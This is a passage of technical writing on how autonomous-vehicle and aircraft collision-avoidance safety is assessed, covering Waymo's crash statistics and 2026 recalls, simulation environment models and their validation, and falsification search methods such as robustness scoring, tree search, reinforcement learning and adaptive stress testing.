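At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. But it reports three serious crashes, a category that includes fatal ones, so at most three crashes were fatal, apart from any for which Waymo had not yet obtained the police report.

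The national rate is a poor standard for this comparison. It includes motorcycles, heavy trucks, freeways, fast rural roads and snow, while Waymo's figures come from passenger cars on city streets in places with little snow. It also measures people killed per mile, whereas Waymo counts how many of its vehicles were in crashes.

A closer comparison is with human drivers in the cities the institute studied, who were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is twice the national death rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, Waymo would have been involved in about six fatal crashes by June 2026.

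If six fatal crashes were expected, chance alone would produce three or fewer about 15% of the time, but none only about once in 400. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many of the three serious crashes were fatal. Even the local rate may be too high a standard, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

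The earlier record, up to the end of 2024, is less informative. The institute found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in that period. At the average human rate, about 1.1 would have been expected over Waymo's 50 million miles, and the chance of having none would have been about one in three.

### The recalls of 2026

In the year these results came out, Waymo recalled its cars for several kinds of dangerous behavior. Waymo owns the cars and usually carries out a recall by changing their software or limiting where they may go, rather than by sending them to a workshop.

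On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

The trouble with closed freeway lanes came back repeatedly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the history of the recall that Waymo decided on in June:

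- On April 11 and 19, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones, six times in all. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures.
- On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognize the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
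- In June, it updated the software on 3,871 vehicles so that they would recognize construction zones better and slow down in them. Freeway driving resumed on June 25.

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more similar incidents between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo changed its software again. A few days later, according to the same report, three cars entered a coned-off lane. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to November 5, so the two reports may describe the same event.

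California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrections, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries in the construction zone. The company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

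On November 19, the company filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, the same number as in the June filing, so that report may have repeated the old figure.

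### Why both records can be true

A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still fail repeatedly in the same unusual situation. A crash rate adds up the contributions of all situations:

crashes per mile = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

The crash rate per mile is the sum of f × c over all situations, where f is how often a situation occurs per mile and c is the chance that it ends in a crash. Ordinary junctions and lane changes dominate the sum because they occur so often. A rare situation hardly affects it, even if the car handles that situation badly.

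Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives 3 million miles a week and meets a closed freeway lane once every 200,000 miles, or 15 times a week. It drives into three of these lanes. If 1 in 100 such entries ends in an injury crash, closed lanes add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles. That would raise Waymo's published overall rate of 0.67 by only 1.5%, but three cars a week driving among construction workers would still alarm the public and any regulator.

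The comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway incidents. Most of those incidents involved no collision and would not have counted as crashes anyway. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets give little information about how a car behaves on a freeway.

The cars in a fleet also make the same mistakes. Human drivers who enter a closed lane usually do so one at a time, for reasons such as drink or distraction. Seven Waymo cars did so in one day because they ran the same software and met the same kind of closure. A fleet can therefore drive for months without a particular failure and then have several close together, so the months without it are less reassuring than the mileage suggests.

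Defenders of driverless cars can reasonably reply that people also drive into closed lanes and floods. If people do so more often per mile than robotaxis do, banning robotaxis could increase the danger. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses. A similar comparison would be harder for closed lanes, because police reports seldom record a driver who enters one and leaves without crashing.

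California's case against Waymo rested less on how often its cars entered construction zones than on the problem recurring after a correction. Waymo had restricted the cars, corrected the software and put them back on the freeway, but within months they did so again. The company had good evidence that its cars were safer than the average driver on city streets, but that evidence could not show whether the next correction would work.

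## Modelling the environment for simulation

A simulator can put a car in front of a closed freeway lane thousands of times in one night, but only if somebody thought of including closed lanes. Its results also depend on how faithfully it imitates the world around the car. An environment model has to supply four things:

- The dynamics describe how vehicles and people move. The crosswalk car stops with less than a meter to spare. If its real brakes manage only 1.9 m/s² instead of 2, it needs 36 m and has 35, so a 5% error in the model hides an overshoot.
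- Other road users have to react to the car.
- The sensor model determines what the car's cameras and radar report, including how large their errors are and how long they last.
- The disturbance model, p(x), says how likely each gust, sensor error or sudden step is. Corso and colleagues also allow this likelihood to depend on the current state, written p(x | s), since a pedestrian is more likely to jump back when a car is close.

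The first three are enough to find failures, but measuring how often the system fails also requires the fourth, which is usually the hardest to get right.

### Scenarios written by experts

The simplest environment model is a hand-written list of situations, such as the crosswalk scene. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for driving software based on vision-language models, has 100 such scenes, including pedestrian encounters, sudden braking, merging and roundabouts, set on a copy of a real road network. The program CARLA simulates the car and the view from it, and a second program, SUMO, controls the background traffic.

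Engineers can write a scenario to test a known danger and repeat it exactly after every software change. But a list of scenarios doesn't include how likely each one is. A car that passes 99 of 100 scenarios scores 99% whether the one it fails happens every day or once in a decade. The list also leaves out any situation that its writers didn't think of.

Searching recorded drives for unusual events helps with the second problem, although the recordings contain few of them. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo's researchers picked out 11 kinds of rare scenario, such as flocks of birds crossing the road and motorcycles out of control, from 6.4 million miles of driving. Together these scenarios made up 0.03% of the data.

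### Encounter models in aviation

Aviation has been building p(x) from data the longest. Regulators required large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) only after several organizations had tested it in millions of simulated encounters. Such encounters come from an encounter model, which describes how two aircraft behave in roughly the last minute before they pass each other, when air traffic control has already failed to keep them apart.

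Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) built the encounter model in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* from nine months of data from more than 120 US radars. They joined the radar returns into tracks and searched for pairs of aircraft that came close enough to be relevant to a system like TCAS. They then removed pairs that were close on purpose, such as aircraft in formation or on parallel runway approaches, which left 411,867 encounters.

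Kochenderfer and colleagues described each encounter between aircraft with 16 variables, including altitude, speeds, climb rates, turn rates, the angle at which the aircraft met and how far apart they passed. These variables depend on one another. An aircraft seldom climbs steeply and turns sharply at the same time, so drawing each variable separately would produce unrealistic flights. A table of every combination would be far too large to fill from the data, so they used a Bayesian network, in which each variable has a small table of probabilities that depends only on the few variables most closely related to it. An algorithm chose the connections that best fitted the data.

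To generate a new encounter, the computer works through these tables:

1. It draws an altitude layer, for example 1,000 to 3,000 feet above the ground.
2. It draws the class of airspace from the row for that layer. Of the 197,960 recorded encounters in this layer, 22,504 were in the airspace around the busiest airports, so it picks that class about 11.4% of the time.
3. It continues through the types of aircraft, their speeds, and their climb and turn rates, and ends with the geometry at the moment of closest approach.
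4. A second network updates both aircraft's climb and turn rates once per second, each depending on its value a second earlier.
5. The computer positions the two flight paths so that the aircraft reach the chosen geometry at the right moment. The simulation normally starts 40 seconds before that and ends 10 seconds after it.

Testers run each encounter twice, once with the collision-avoidance system and once without, and compare the results:

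risk ratio = P(near miss | encounter, with the system) / P(near miss | encounter, without it)

In an invented example, a million encounters produce 2,000 near misses without the system. With it, 200 of these remain, but its advice causes 50 new near misses between aircraft that would have passed safely. The risk ratio is 250/2,000, or 0.125. The simulation has to include encounters that are harmless without the system, because the 50 new near misses come from them.

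Multiplying the probability of a near miss per encounter by the number of encounters per flight hour gives the number of near misses per flight hour. The radar data contained about 0.02 encounters per flight hour, most of them harmless. In the invented example, the system would reduce near misses from one per 25,000 flight hours to one per 200,000.

According to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of collision about eightfold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews follow its advice. Some of the recorded flights probably included pilots responding to TCAS, and Kochenderfer and colleagues could not remove that effect. They expected it to cause little bias, partly because US pilots responded to relatively few advisories. That low response rate also implies that airlines got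 a smaller reduction than 62-fold in practice at the time.

Encounter models also go out of date. In *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) trace their history from a US model of the 1980s, which was based on 1,683 encounters and covered only vertical motion. Later models added horizontal motion but let each aircraft maneuver only once in each dimension. Real radar tracks often showed several maneuvers, which are harder for a collision-avoidance system to follow, so tests based on the older models were too easy. By 2008 the US models were more than a decade old and did not reflect the growth of regional jets or the smaller vertical separation that airliners now keep at high altitude. For new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, there may be too little data to build a model, in which case its builders have to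 rely on expert judgment.

### Traffic models learned from driving data

A busy street has too many road users for tables like these, so developers train neural networks on recorded traffic. The standard benchmark is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to *ECoSim* (2026), a model has to simulate up to 128 road users for eight seconds and produce 32 versions of each scene. The scorer uses these versions to calculate how probable the recorded values are for features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and distance to the edge of the road. A high score means the recorded traffic looks typical of what the model generates.

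Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, report the highest score in their comparison, 0.787, but five other models came within 0.002 of it. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), which presents a model whose drivers a tester can make more cautious or more aggressive, gives the scores for the two ends of the scale:

| Traffic model | Movement | Interaction | Fit to the road | Overall |
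|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.399 |
| Model with adjustable drivers | 0.473 | 0.748 | 0.809 | 0.715 |
| *AutoWorld* | 0.493 | 0.814 | 0.919 | 0.787 |
| The recorded traffic itself | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.833 |

The best models have thus closed about 89% of the gap between a very crude model and real traffic. The 2025 edition added a feature for traffic-light violations, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. *RLFTSim* (2026) therefore recalculates older results with the new weights.

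A traffic model can score well on average realism and still reproduce dangerous events unrealistically. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, was trained on 52 days of human driving. It collided more often than models that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, which scored 0.68 to 0.725. The realism benchmark also scores only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a check that covers every moving road user.

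Simulated traffic still collides far more often than real traffic. On nuPlan, another collection of recorded drives, *AutoWorld* had a collision rate of 8.1%, and six rival models had rates of 24–37%. When a separate planner drove the test car, as it would in a real test, *AutoWorld*'s traffic collided with it in 10–13% of cases. Human drivers in the cities that the insurers' institute studied had about four police-reportable crashes per million miles. At 25 mph, that is one crash in about 4.4 million eight-second stretches of driving. Even with 100 vehicles in each scene, only about one scene in 44,000 would include a crash.

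Some of the simulated collisions may be trivial overlaps, and the benchmarks' safety measures are imperfect. By the measure in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents*, even recorded traffic is off the road in about 17% of cases. Even so, simulated drivers crash far too often for a tester to estimate a mature car's crash rate from such a simulator, because most of the crashes would be the simulated drivers' fault.

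Most traffic models learn from a simplified record in which each road user is a moving box. A driver who slows down at a blind corner is reacting to the wall that hides the side street, but the record shows only a box slowing down. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues added a network that predicts what lidar will detect in the surroundings. In scenes where much was hidden from view, their model had a collision rate of 15%, compared with 58% for a comparable model trained on boxes alone.

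Another remedy is to penalize crashes in training. *Apollo World* (2026), a simulator from Baidu, trains first on recorded motion, then on the results of its own predictions, and finally with penalties for collisions and for crossing hard barriers. If a simulated driver is still about to do something implausible, a conventional planner takes over.

These corrections can go too far. Real people sometimes run red lights or drift out of their lane, and a simulator that removes every crash may also remove this behavior. A car tested only among careful drivers will look safer than it is. *Apollo World* lets testers choose more aggressive behavior, but someone still has to decide how common such drivers are, which again means estimating p(x).

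### Simulators that generate sensor data

To test a car that steers from camera images, a simulator must generate images as well as traffic. Programs such as CARLA produce the images with computer graphics, which gives full control over the scene but looks artificial. Reconstruction simulators build a three-dimensional copy of a place from a recorded drive and show it from the simulated car's current position. According to *WorldOcc* (2026), these simulators include no learned model of how other road users act. In one of the simulators that *Lao Siji* uses, for example, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

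Generative simulators instead produce new sensor data with a neural network trained on large amounts of video. Waymo (2026) introduced one in *The Waymo World Model* that generates both camera images and lidar data. It is based on Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind. A simulation can begin with a real event and continue with generated images once the simulated car acts differently from the recorded one. In The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo says the video model's general knowledge lets the company explore situations its fleet has never encountered.

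*Apollo World* combines generated sensor data with traffic that reacts to the car. At each step, one network moves the other road users and a second generates matching camera and lidar data. The car's software then chooses an action, and the cycle repeats. Baidu uses the simulator for single scenes and for whole virtual taxi rides, in which a mistake early in the trip affects what the car meets later. Testers can also replay a recorded incident with variations to check a fix.

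Generating scenes with a video model could address the complaint that a simulator contains only what its developers thought of. But the model does not provide a reliable probability for a generated scene, because its training data does not show how often a fleet will encounter it. If the event has never happened, there is also no real recording to check the generated lidar against.

Researchers often judge generated video by its statistical similarity to real video. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) warns against relying on this alone and recommends also measuring how accurately the model predicts the scene and how safely the car drives. A generated image can look perfect to a person but lack the lens glare that makes a detector fail. A more direct check is to run the same driving software on real and generated images of the same moment and compare its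 decisions.

### How model errors reach the answer

In the toy system, a run fails when a disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 5. If the true standard deviation is 1.1, failures are almost ten times as common as the model predicts. The same 10% error does much less harm when failures are common:

| A run fails when the disturbance exceeds | Probability in the model | True probability | Factor |
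|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.182 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 3.19 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 |

The safer the system, the more its estimated failure rate depends on small errors in the environment model. Running more simulations does not correct for these errors, because the estimate converges to the failure rate in the model, not the real one.

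Engineers can measure the spread of ordinary sensor noise well. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 5,000 independent measurements give the standard deviation to within about 1%, which leaves an error of roughly 30% in the failure probability. The shape of the distribution is harder to establish. In a sample of 100 measurements, a disturbance that follows a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation of 1, looks much like a normal one, but it exceeds 5 about 400 times as often. Only the rarest measurements would reveal the difference, and a sample usually doesn't include them.

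Comparisons between two systems are less sensitive to errors in the assumed standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1, a system that tolerates disturbances up to 5 fails 110 times less often than one that tolerates them up to 4. With a standard deviation of 1.1, it fails about 50 times less often. The ratio changes by about a factor of two, while the first system's failure rate changes by almost a factor of ten. This is one reason to trust a risk ratio more than an absolute rate.

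However, an error that affects only the runs with the system still distorts the risk ratio. TCAS works only if pilots follow its advice, and they are more willing to do so in some encounters than in others. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the crew of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. Suppose pilots follow 80% of all advisories, but only 35% of those in encounters that would end in a near miss without TCAS. A model that applies the 80% rate to every encounter predicts that 20% of the near misses will remain, when the true share would be 65%.

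### How engineers validate a simulator

A simulator must itself be validated. Kochenderfer and colleagues divide this task into three checks: whether the extracted features represent real encounters, whether the sampling program reproduces the probabilities in the tables, and whether the simulated aircraft fly the paths the features describe.

Kochenderfer and colleagues first compared the model with the radar data on characteristics they had not built into it. The two aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46% of real encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 generated ones. Encounters in which the aircraft were already close 40 seconds beforehand made up 0.34% of the real encounters and 0.56% of those generated. They took this as evidence that the model was realistic. But both differences are about three times what chance would produce, so the model is slightly wrong in both respects. The second error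 is on the cautious side, because the model generates too many of these slow approaches, which are difficult for TCAS.

This kind of check covers only ordinary encounters. To find out whether simulated failures also happen in reality, engineers have to stage some of them physically. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They simulated a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, as it approached a pedestrian who might hesitate while crossing. They then repeated selected cases on a test track in California with a real car and a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

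The simulator was therefore good at picking out cases worth testing, even though more than a third of the simulated failures did not recur on the track. But it would have given a poor estimate of the failure rate. Suppose 2% of all simulated runs are unsafe and both percentages apply to every run. The true failure rate would then be about 8%, and five out of six real failures would come from runs that were safe in simulation. This is only an illustration, since Fremont and colleagues chose the track cases instead of drawing them at random, but it shows how a small error rate among the "safe" runs can account for most of the real failures.

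In *Mind the Gap!* (2022), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small physical car with a detailed digital copy. They gave both cars' steering networks degraded images and images altered to mislead them. Some kinds of test had the same outcome on both cars, so running those on the physical car would be unnecessary. Other kinds had different outcomes despite the copy's detail, although the network's uncertainty in simulation sometimes helped predict what the physical car would do.

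Aircraft developers use staged flights in the same way. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the successor to TCAS, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct both the simulator and the system. The aircraft had to stay safely apart throughout, so these flights could confirm how the equipment tracks another aircraft and when it gives advice, but not what happens in a real near miss. The developers then found further changes to make to the alerts and tracking software during nine months of ordinary flying across the United States.

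### Doyle's catch

In *The Risks of Autonomy* (2016), the safety researcher David Woods uses the name "Doyle's catch" for the control engineer John Doyle's warning that modern simulation tools make it fairly easy to demonstrate almost anything, as long as the conditions are idealized enough. A successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a system is robust enough for the real world.

Product development makes the problem worse. Engineers usually fix a system until it passes their simulated tests, so it becomes best at handling the situations and errors in their model. A late test in the same simulator then provides even less evidence about how the system handles what the model leaves out.

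Aviation deals with errors in the environment model mainly by continually correcting it with field data. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory to climb or descend, it also broadcasts the advisory, and regulators collect these broadcasts and radar data on nearby aircraft. Researchers can then see how often advisories occur, whether they help and how the traffic has changed. This works well for common events such as unnecessary alerts, but it is slow for collisions, because jet airliners now have about one every 650 million flight hours. It also cannot begin until the system is in the air.

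Engineers can also replace the single model with a family of models and report the worst result. If they know only that the standard deviation in the toy system lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the failure probability lies between 1.4 in 100 million and 2.7 in a million. The system meets a requirement of at most one failure per million runs at a standard deviation of 1 but not at 1.1, so they cannot claim to have met it. This bound may not hold if the true distribution lies outside the family. The heavy-tailed distribution above has a standard deviation of exactly 1, yet its failure probability is more than 40 times the family's upper limit.

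The most modest use of simulation is to find failures, not to certify failure rates. Engineers can check a simulated crash by studying what the software did or by repeating the scene on a track. If the crash is an artifact of the simulator, they have lost some time. They cannot check a failure rate this way, because confirming it would take as many real miles as simulation was meant to save. But regulators still need a failure rate, which they cannot get from a list of repaired failures.

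## Searching for failures over sequences of events

To find a failure in simulation, a tester has to choose the right disturbances in the right order. Suppose ten disturbances are possible at each step, such as ten gusts of wind. Two steps allow 100 sequences, three allow 1,000, and 50 allow 10⁵⁰. A computer that simulated a billion sequences per second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to try them all, and each additional step would multiply that time by ten.

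The huge number of possible sequences makes failures hard to find only if failures are rare. Suppose each of eight steps has ten equally likely disturbances, and a crash requires one particular disturbance at each step. Random sampling then causes the crash about once in 100 million runs. But if the tester could tell from a score after each step whether the choice was right, they could work out the steps one at a time in at most 80 tries. Search methods depend on this kind of feedback and do badly when it is missing or misleading.

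### Scoring a run

A verdict of pass or fail gives a search no direction. Two aircraft that just avoid a near miss pass the test, and so do two that stay ten miles apart. Many search programs therefore use robustness, a number that measures how far a trajectory is from violating a safety property. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the property and negative if the trajectory violates it. A few rules turn a formula into a score:

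- For a simple condition such as h ≥ 500, the robustness is the margin, h − 500.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "At all times" takes the smallest value during the run, and "at some time" takes the largest.

Two aircraft avoid a near mid-air collision as long as they are always at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically. With hₜ and vₜ for the two distances at time t, the robustness is:

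ρ = the minimum over all t of max(hₜ − 500, vₜ − 100)

In this invented encounter, two aircraft cross at a relative speed of 600 feet per second while the vertical gap between them shrinks:

| Second | Horizontal distance (ft) | Vertical distance (ft) | h − 500 | v − 100 | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,237 | 240 | 737 | 140 | 737 |
| 2 | 671 | 210 | 171 | 110 | 171 |
| 3 | 300 | 180 | −200 | 80 | 80 |
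| 4 | 671 | 150 | 171 | 50 | 171 |
| 5 | 1,237 | 120 | 737 | 20 | 737 |

The smallest number in the last column is 80, so the robustness is 80 feet. The search can try changes to the pilots' movements and keep those that lower the robustness. If the aircraft were 90 feet apart vertically at second 3, the robustness would be −10 feet and the run would be a failure.

Robustness can mislead a search when a property combines quantities on different scales. One standard test problem requires that if a car's engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first four. To violate this, the search has to keep the engine below 3,000 while the car reaches 35 within four seconds. The robustness is the larger of the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the peak road speed. If the engine peaks at 3,500, the score is 500 whether the car reaches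 a speed of 20 or 34, so the score doesn't reflect progress on road speed. Rescaling the two quantities helps, but Corso and colleagues point out that this requires knowing their ranges, which testers may not know in advance.

A lower score also doesn't always mean more danger. Suppose that in one run the pedestrian at the crosswalk freezes in the lane and the car stops gently 0.8 m away. In another, the pedestrian hurries and the car passes 2 m behind them at full speed. A score based on distance ranks the first run as closer to failure, even though a slightly slower pedestrian would have died in the second.

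### Optimizing the whole run

Black-box optimization treats the full list of disturbances, x, as a single point and looks for the point with the lowest score. Simulated annealing is one of the simplest versions:

1. Run the simulator with a random x and record the score.
2. Change x slightly and run the simulator again.
3. If the score falls, keep the new x. If it rises by an amount Δ, keep the new x with probability e^(−βΔ).
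4. Repeat, gradually increasing β.

The third step lets the search leave a local minimum, where every small change to x makes the score worse but a quite different x would cause a failure. With β = 0.05 per foot, the search accepts a change that raises the score by 20 feet about 37% of the time, compared with about once in 22,000 times with β = 0.5 per foot.

Other optimizers aim to use fewer runs. Bayesian optimization, for example, fits a statistical approximation to the scores so far, then runs the simulator where the approximation predicts a low score or is most uncertain. This is useful when each run takes a lot of computing time, but the usual approximation works poorly with many variables or many runs.

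All these methods require only that the simulator accept a list of disturbances and return a score, so they work even if a supplier hides everything else. Their weakness is that they search over whole runs, so the search space grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Testers often shrink the search space by setting disturbances at only a few moments and interpolating between them. In one standard problem, a car simulated for 50 seconds must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, so it chooses only ten numbers. Such a search can miss failures that require faster changes, so some methods also search for the best spacing between these moments.

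### What the falsification competition shows

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares falsification programs. Each program attempts to violate each requirement ten times, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, and the organizers check the failures that participants submit (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). The number of simulations a program needs matters as well as its success rate, because a single run of some industrial models takes hours.

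Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried a language model on 21 of the competition's requirements. Their program gives the model the requirement and the names of the inputs. After each run, it adds the score and the moment that determined it, and the model proposes the next run. They compared the results with random sampling and with the best program in the 2025 competition. The numbers in parentheses are the average simulations per successful attempt:

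| Requirement | Random sampling | Best 2025 program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car's speed stays at or below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (4.8) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| A fighter jet's automatic recovery keeps it off the ground | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (1.0) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| Five cars in a line keep their distance | 7 of 10 (338) | 10 of 10 (111) | 10 of 10 (9.0) |
| A car that shifts into first gear stays there for 2.5 seconds | 1 of 10 (923) | 10 of 10 (8.7) | 0 of 10 |
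| A levitating magnet settles near its target | 10 of 10 (39) | 10 of 10 (2.0) | 1 of 10 (97) |
| The pressure in a steam condenser stays within limits | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (45) | 0 of 10 |

The language model did best, or tied for best, on 14 of the 21 requirements. On six of them, its first proposal always caused a failure. A numerical optimizer has no information before its first run, but a language model can infer from the word "throttle" that pressing it makes a car go faster. In the speed problem, full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards narrowly misses a failure, with a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, while full throttle throughout gives 120.2. The model may also have learned about some of these test problems in training, because they are public.

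The model did poorly where the names suggest no obvious plan, and on the magnet it did worse than random sampling. This may be partly because Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues limited it to 100 simulations per attempt to save money, although random sampling needed only 39 on average.

FReaK is the best 2025 program in all six rows. It learns a simplified model of the system from simulations, calculates which inputs bring that model closest to failure and tries them in the real simulator. FReaK did not enter in 2026. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), most programs in the 2024 competition found no crash for the jet. FReaK and the language model now find one in a single simulation.

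### Growing a tree of states

Optimizing whole runs wastes effort if many of them start in the same way. Tree search stores the situations it has already reached and continues from them. The best-known version is the rapidly exploring random tree, which engineers first used to plan robots' movements. For the crosswalk, each point in the tree is a state, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian:

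1. The program picks a random target state, whether or not the system can reach it.
2. It finds the state in the tree that is nearest to the target.
3. From there, it tries several disturbances for one time step and keeps the one that ends nearest to the target.
4. It adds the resulting state to the tree.
5. It repeats this until a new state is a failure or the tree has filled enough of the space.

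Random targets are more likely to fall in large unexplored regions, so the tree grows toward situations the program has not yet simulated. The program also saves computing time by not repeating the beginning of each run. Trying five disturbances from a state 40 steps into a run takes five simulated steps, while starting from the beginning each time would take about 200.

This saving is possible only if the simulator exposes its state and can restart from any stored state. If it can't restart, the program has to replay the earlier steps each time, which gives the same result only if nothing in the simulator varies outside the program's control. Many industrial simulators don't meet these conditions.

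It is also hard to define the "nearest" state. Two states in which the car is 10 m from the pedestrian are close together if only position counts, but at 2 m/s the car can stop easily, while at 13 m/s it needs about 12 m even when braking at 7 m/s². Ignoring speed therefore leads the program to extend the wrong branch. Including it requires deciding how many meters count as much as one meter per second, and there is no obviously right answer.

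Many targets are also impossible to reach, such as a pedestrian moving sideways through a wall at 10 m/s. The program then keeps choosing the same few states at the edge of what is possible and adds little new. Corso and colleagues describe two remedies. The program can penalize states from which the tree has repeatedly failed to grow, or choose targets closer to the region it has already reached. They also describe a version that works backwards from a failure, which did better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control. Long runs can still require impractically large trees.

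### Learning which disturbances cause trouble

Reinforcement learning trains an opponent for the system under test. At each time step, the opponent observes the situation and chooses a disturbance. Its reward is higher if the run ends in a failure, and over many runs it learns a policy, a rule for choosing disturbances. For example, an opponent for a self-driving car might learn to make a pedestrian hesitate whenever the car starts to speed up.

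A policy does not have to store a separate disturbance for every moment, so this approach can handle long runs. It also tolerates randomness that the tester does not control. The simulator must be able to run one step at a time and restart from the beginning, but it does not need to restart from the middle of a run. Most versions also require the simulator to output its state after each step, although some choose each disturbance based on the earlier ones instead.

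CRLFal, a new entry in the 2026 competition, uses reinforcement learning and rewards its opponent at every step for how much that step contributed to violating the requirement, instead of waiting for the final score. It found a violation of the speed limit in all ten attempts, with 31 simulations on average, and of the first-gear requirement in all ten, with 41. Random sampling found a speed-limit violation in none of ten attempts and a first-gear violation in one of ten, but the comparison is loose because CRLFal used a different input format.

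Training an opponent can take many runs, and the result depends heavily on the settings. When Warner and colleagues trained one against their commercial truck for 300 runs at a learning rate of 0.0003, it caused a collision in 96% of them. The learning rate determines how much the network changes after each batch of experience. At rates of 0.001 and 0.00005, only 3% of the runs ended in a collision. A tester who had tried only those two rates might have concluded that the truck was very safe.

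### Adaptive stress testing

An opponent that is rewarded only for crashes will learn to cause absurd ones. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Koren and colleagues used it for their crosswalk search. The objective is:

maximize p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_N | s_N), over all sequences that end in a failure

Here p(xₜ | sₜ) is the likelihood of the disturbance at step t in the current state. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so the method adds their logarithms instead. The most likely sequence is then the one with the lowest total cost, where the cost of each step is:

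| Situation | Cost |
|---|---|
| The system has failed | 0 |
| The run has ended without a failure | λ |
| Any other step | −log p(xₜ ∣ sₜ) |

The minus sign gives unlikely disturbances a higher cost. Corso and colleagues' survey prints the last entry as log p, which is correct for a reward but, when used as a cost, would favor unlikely disturbances.

Suppose each disturbance follows a standard normal distribution. The negative log-likelihood of a disturbance of size x is then x²/2 plus a constant. If a disturbance of 3 followed by two of 0 causes a crash, the total over the three steps is 4.5 plus constants. If three disturbances of 1 also cause a crash, their total is only 1.5 plus the same constants, so this sequence is about 20 times more likely. The search therefore favors a crash that results from several small errors over one that needs a single extreme error.

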